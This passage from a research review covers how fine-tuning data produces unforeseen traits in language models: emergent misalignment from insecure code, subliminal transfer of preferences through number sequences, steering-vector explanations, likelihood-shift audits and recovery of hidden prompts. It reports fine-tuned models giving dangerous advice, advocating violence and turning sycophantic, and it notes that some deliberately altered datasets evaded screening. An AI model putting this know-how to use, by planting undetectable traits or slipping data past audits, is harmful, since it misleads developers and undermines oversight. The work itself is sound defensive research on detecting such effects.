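Frontier models predicted a dataset's effects better when they were also shown how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data. Their AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and most of the gain came from the first weaker model. A developer who can train one small model on a doubtful dataset will probably learn more from its behaviour than from having another model read the text.

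There is less evidence that forecasts help developers repair a dataset. Removing the examples that the system flagged in UltraChat, a public chat dataset, reduced misaligned multiple-choice answers in all four models tested. For GPT-4.1, however, removing the same number of examples at random reduced them more. In open-ended conversations, GPT-4.1 did not behave clearly better when trained on the filtered data than on the original. The forecasts may therefore reflect what changes multiple-choice answers more than what changes ordinary behaviour. The benchmark also covers only SFT on 1,000 examples at a time.

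None of these forecasts identifies which prompts will bring out an effect. For emergent misalignment, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that the most affected prompts tend to be those whose activations were closest to the training data's before the model was trained on it.

### Training a model to predict its own generalisation

The models that forecast their own training poorly were only prompted to do so, but other researchers have trained models for this task. The model receives examples from a dataset and a question on another subject, and has to give the answer it would give after fine-tuning on that dataset. Placing the examples in a prompt is a poor substitute for fine-tuning. Examples of insecure code, for instance, can cause emergent misalignment through fine-tuning but not through a prompt.

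The researchers built 100 small datasets of bad advice on subjects such as careers, education and finance. They fine-tuned a model on each of 50 of these datasets and recorded its answers to questions from the other 49. They then trained the original model to predict those answers and tested it on combinations that included the remaining 50 datasets. A judge scored how harmful the predicted and real answers were, and the researchers compared the scores.

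With a 4-billion-parameter model, the trained predictor came closer to the real scores than the same model without this training. It also did better than baselines that ignored either the model's training dataset or the question's subject. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the method failed, and a baseline that ignored the training dataset did better. In another experiment, which used unrelated personal preferences and a 14-billion-parameter model, the predictor picked up links such as one between wanting to be an artist and handling stress with creative activities.

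Most people could probably guess those links too. Someone who has seen that training on bad career advice leads a model to give bad financial advice can expect the same from training on bad educational advice. The researchers wanted to test effects that people would not foresee, but could not reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Test cases could now come from the collection of surprising datasets, whose effects were measured in a model of 1.7 billion parameters.

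## Which learned traits leave no mark that these measures can see?

A reviewer can miss a side effect even after finding the content that causes it. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. The code was full of flaws that a judge model could have counted, but a reviewer could not have predicted the advice from the count. In other cases, the text contains nothing relevant to find. When a model that researchers have told to love cats writes lists of numbers and a second model trains on them, the second model becomes more likely to say that its favourite animal is the cat.

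### Visible content with an unforeseen effect

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that after training only on insecure code, GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity.

Researchers train another copy of the model on secure code to check that the security flaws are responsible, and not code in general. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) did this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, using the same settings for both copies of each. Every copy gave 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment. Scores fell in all four models after training on insecure code.

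The same data affects some models much more than others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found that misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a deception test, 19.5 on TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods) and 13.4 on a general alignment test. It then trained 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on secure and insecure code. Only two, both very large, became consistently misaligned, so a statistic computed from the text alone can't predict which models the data will affect.

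The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. Domingues and colleagues note that most studies use about fifty questions or fewer, and that the results change with the questions, the judge and the score that counts as misaligned. They tested eight open models on 13 datasets, using 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment sometimes differed substantially in which behaviours had increased. An auditor who knows only that a dataset causes misalignment therefore doesn't know which behaviours to test for.

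The other well-known example involves data that looks harmless. As Ye and colleagues summarise it, researchers fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and the model took on a nineteenth-century persona. If a reviewer compared the data's word counts with those of a modern reference dataset, the old names would rank among the largest differences. A language model asked to describe how the datasets differ would probably mention the names too. Both findings would be correct, but the reviewer would not learn from them that the fine-tuned model might get the century wrong when asked what year it is.

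One explanation for both results is that fine-tuning changes the kind of speaker the model imitates. People who used those bird names lived long ago and had other habits of their time, and someone who hands over code with undisclosed security holes may be malicious in other ways. Other researchers attribute emergent misalignment to properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues say nobody can yet test these explanations against one another, because each is based on different datasets, models and training settings.

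If the persona explanation is right, a reviewer who has verified that a dataset uses outdated bird names could ask what else is typical of people who write that way. The answer would still be a guess about what the model will learn, and both researchers and frontier models often guess wrong. Predicting where a known effect will appear is easier. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, answers tended to be more harmful when the test prompt was closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

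### Traits that pass through numbers

Subliminal learning is the passing of a trait from one model to another through data that does not mention the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
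2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards any answer that is badly formatted or contains anything besides numbers and separators.
4. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the cat prompt.
5. Researchers ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and sample 100 answers to each.

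When the preferred animal was the wolf, the student, Qwen2.5 7B, mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers under its default system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. The same procedure had no effect with dolphins. The researchers who discovered subliminal learning found it most reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and they also passed traits through code and written-out reasoning.

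The filter in step 3 removed 23–38% of the number data in the original experiments, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). But it checks only that each answer has the right format, so it can't remove a difference in how often the teacher produced particular numbers.

That difference carries part of the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. It then built artificial sequences by drawing every number at random from those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. Students trained on the artificial sequences still acquired 40–92% as much of the preference as students trained on the real ones. The models were very small (160 million parameters).

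A test of word frequencies could therefore detect some of this data, if the auditor had numbers written by the same model without the animal prompt. The test would produce a list of numbers that occur slightly too often, but a person reading the list could not tell whether it stood for dogs or owls, or for anything at all. If the reference numbers came from a different model, the test would also pick up many harmless differences.

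*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how numbers can carry a preference. The cat prompt shifts the teacher's activations in one direction. In a conversation about animals, this shift makes the word "cat" more likely. When the teacher is writing numbers, the same shift changes the probabilities of the digits in a way that depends on the particular model. A student that learns to match those probabilities acquires a similar shift, which affects its answers about animals.

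Blank and colleagues tested this by removing the direction from the teacher's activations while leaving the cat prompt in place. The resulting numbers passed on almost none of the preference. Cancelling the change along the corresponding direction in a trained student removed more than half of the effect. Across 16 animals, students tended to learn the preference if adding that animal's direction to an untrained model made it name the animal (a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the direction did nothing, and the students didn't learn the preference.

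Other researchers found that the signal is concentrated at a few tokens, where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different digits. Nief and colleagues report that excluding those tokens from training eliminates the effect. This finding about where the signal lies in the data is compatible with the account based on directions, which explains how the signal gets into the student.

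### Measuring the shift in likelihood

The trait changes the probabilities of ordinary tokens, so an auditor needs a model to detect it. Let s be a trait prompt such as "You love cats". The likelihood shift of an answer y to a prompt x is

log p(y | x, s) − log p(y | x)

where p is the probability the model gives to the answer. The shift is positive if the trait prompt makes the answer more probable. An auditor can compute it for every answer in a dataset by running the model over the data twice, with and without the trait prompt. This requires access to the model's probabilities but no training.

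A shift can be too small to notice in one answer but clear across a whole dataset. Suppose the cat prompt raises the log-probability of the answers by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A typical answer becomes only 2% more probable, and about 48% of answers become less probable. With 10,000 independent answers, the standard error of the average is 0.5/√10,000, or 0.005, so the average is four standard errors above zero. The shifts add up to 200, so the whole dataset is e²⁰⁰ times more probable with the cat prompt than without it.

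Small shifts can also add up during training. If the answers are slightly more probable for a model that loves cats, then becoming more like that model lowers the average loss, while the effects of peculiarities in single answers partly cancel out. Blank and colleagues found a small but consistent push in the teacher's direction in the training updates. Whether this push accumulates depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns each calculation into a change in the weights. With the simplest rule, a few parameters with very large updates outweighed the push, and the student did not learn the preference. The student did learn it with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the updates for each parameter.

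The auditor should compare the average shift with the shift on a reference dataset with similar prompts, not just with zero. If the model itself wrote the answers under the trait prompt, the expected shift is the KL divergence between its answers with and without that prompt, which can't be negative, and if it wrote them without the prompt, the expected shift is zero or below. But if people or another model wrote the answers, the average could be positive or negative for reasons unrelated to the trait. For example, a prompt about loving cats might raise the probability of any warm, chatty answer, so the auditor should also try the prompt with other animals in place of cats.

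For a preference pair, the measure is the chosen answer's shift minus the rejected answer's shift. A positive average means the trait prompt would move the model's preferences in the same direction as the data, so DPO may strengthen the trait.

An auditor should measure the data with the model that will train on it, because the signal may not show up in another model. Blank and colleagues added each model's own trait directions to its activations and measured how much this improved its predictions of trait-bearing answers. The improvement was most reliable when the same model had written the answers. Adding OLMo 3's directions made OLMo 3 worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen, so an auditor who measured Qwen's data with OLMo 3 could wrongly conclude that the data was clean.

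### Recovering the hidden prompt

The likelihood shift is useful only if the auditor has thought of the trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, instead search for the system prompt under which the untrained model best predicts the dataset. If the teacher's prompt was s*, the average loss under any prompt s is

H + KL(p with s* | p with s)

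where H is the entropy of the teacher's answers, which doesn't depend on s. The KL divergence is zero when s is s*, so no prompt can give a lower loss than the true one.

Hu and colleagues also prove that no other prompt does equally well if the model's starting weights come from a continuous random distribution and its training took a finite number of gradient steps. Under these conditions, two different prompts produce different probabilities, except in cases that have zero probability of arising. The argument as a whole also assumes unlimited data, answers sampled from the model's full probabilities, and no filtering.

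Real experiments violate some of these assumptions because datasets are finite, researchers filter them, and computers store weights with limited precision. Even under ideal conditions, the proof doesn't establish how much worse the second-best prompt would be, and no practical method can try every prompt. Hu and colleagues therefore present the proof as motivation for the search and test by experiment whether the search works.

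The method first replaces the words of the system prompt with 128 adjustable embeddings and trains them to lower the loss on the dataset, leaving the model unchanged. It then asks the same model to state its system prompt in words. Because the reply is often generic, the method builds the final prompt sentence by sentence. In each of 12 rounds, it samples 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best partial prompts, measures the loss of each extended prompt on 256 training examples, and keeps the four prompts with the lowest loss.

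They tested the method on number sequences from Qwen2.5 7B, with cats, dogs, eagles and owls as the preferred animals. Each search method had five attempts per animal. The table also shows how often the untrained model named the right animal as its favourite when given each prompt.

| System prompt | Loss on the dataset | Model names the animal | Prompts that name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's | 0.410 | 98% | – |
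| None | 0.523 | 4% | – |
| Recovered by Hu and colleagues | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |
| Recovered by LARGO, an earlier method | 0.445 | 80% | 17 of 20 |
| Best token-level search | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| Proposed by a language model | 0.551 | 9% | 0 of 20 |

The language model in the last row was GPT-5.4-mini, which received examples from the dataset and the scores of its earlier proposals. One of its prompts for the cat data asked the model to act as a strict solver of number puzzles. That reasonably describes everything a reader can see in the data, but on average GPT-5.4-mini's prompts predicted the data worse than no prompt at all. The propose-and-verify methods for comparing datasets would probably fail in the same way.

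The losses are evidently averages per token, since the total loss for a whole list of numbers would be much higher. If so, the teacher's prompt makes each token about 12% more probable on average, and an answer of 40 tokens about 90 times more probable. So the signal is quite strong when measured with the right model, even though people can't read it.

A low loss alone doesn't identify the trait. The best token-level search closed more than 60% of the gap in loss between no prompt and the teacher's prompt, but its prompts were gibberish and hardly affected which animal the model named. Like the new method, LARGO has the model put trained embeddings into words, and it did almost as well. That step therefore seems to matter more than the sentence-by-sentence search.

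Hu and colleagues also applied the method to two sets of 25,000 real preference pairs from the Tulu 2.5 data, one selected to make models sycophantic and the other to make them misaligned. For almost all of the five student models, at least one of three attempts recovered a prompt from which another language model could usually guess the trait. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never suggested either trait. This control matters to an auditor, who needs to know that the method won't flag every dataset.

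The recovered prompts can contain invented details. One correctly described flattery but also included a judgmental attitude toward carbohydrates. A single prompt may also capture only a dataset's most prominent effect. All the datasets in the study were built to carry a trait, so the results don't show how often ordinary post-training data carries one. Hu and colleagues leave other surprising effects, such as those of training on insecure code or old bird names, to future work.

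### How general is the effect?

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and common way of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each of the model's original weight matrices W₀ unchanged and learns a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are narrow matrices, r is their rank, and α scales the addition. A higher rank allows more complicated changes. The table shows how often students trained on wolf numbers mentioned wolves. The rate before training was 8.9%.

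| LoRA rank | Default system prompt in training and test | ChatGPT system prompt in training and test | Default prompt in training, none in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 61.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 97.9% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 36.0% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 17.9% | 10.7% |

Subliminal learning rises and then falls as the rank used in low-rank training increases, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw it only with low-rank training. Both findings apply to the open models the groups tested.

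The system prompt matters just as much. A student that strongly prefers wolves under its training prompt can seem almost normal without a system prompt. Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to tokens that appeared in both training and testing, such as the name "Qwen" in the default prompt. An auditor checking a trained model for hidden preferences should therefore test it with the system prompt from its training and any others it will be used with.

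Other evidence suggests that "artefact of LoRA" is too narrow a description. When Hu and colleagues trained only the token embedding matrix, without LoRA, the effect grew stronger. Two Llama models that had shown almost no subliminal learning under the usual method now acquired the preference. The search for hidden prompts had already recovered the animals from those models' training data, so the trait was present in the data and the training method determined whether the student learned it. A recovered prompt therefore shows that a model might learn a trait, but does not predict that it will.

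OpenAI's models, which show subliminal learning most consistently, are another difficulty for the claim. Researchers can fine-tune them only through OpenAI's own service, which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes as training all the weights, though Nief and colleagues say OpenAI doesn't disclose how it works. If it does train all the weights, the most consistent examples of subliminal learning don't involve LoRA. Even if the effect were confined to LoRA, it would still matter to the many developers who use LoRA.

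Researchers also disagree about whether a trait can pass between unrelated models. It mostly does not pass through number sequences, which fits the finding that the direction's effect on numbers is specific to each model, but ordinary language seems to transmit traits more widely. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites evidence that natural-language data can transmit a trait between models with different architectures, and suggests that early attempts mostly failed because they used numbers. In the preference-data experiments, Hu and colleagues chose the pairs using OLMo 2 1B, but the pairs also changed the behaviour of four unrelated models. Post-training data is mostly ordinary language, so the failures with numbers are only limited reassurance. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that some deliberately altered datasets survived screening by word frequencies,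 clustering and judge models.

Some traits pass from teacher to student more easily than others. Ye and colleagues used subliminal methods to build some of their datasets with surprising side effects, and found the methods worked better for preferences than for open-ended behaviours. The student may also acquire a related trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students often became more likely to choose related colours as well as the teacher's. Nief and colleagues saw students of wolf-loving teachers name the wolverine, an answer that a search for the exact preference could miscount.

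Two datasets made in the same way can also have different effects. When Nief and colleagues repeated their experiments, the random seed used to generate the numbers mattered much more than the seed used in training. A developer who finds no effect from one batch of a teacher's output therefore can't assume that the next batch will have none.

Traits can even pass to a student that never trains on the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student writes its own answers and a judge model with a trait scores them. The trait can reach the student through the scores alone if the judge tends to give slightly higher scores to answers that become more probable as the student moves towards the trait. An auditor who examined the prompts before training would find no sign of the trait.
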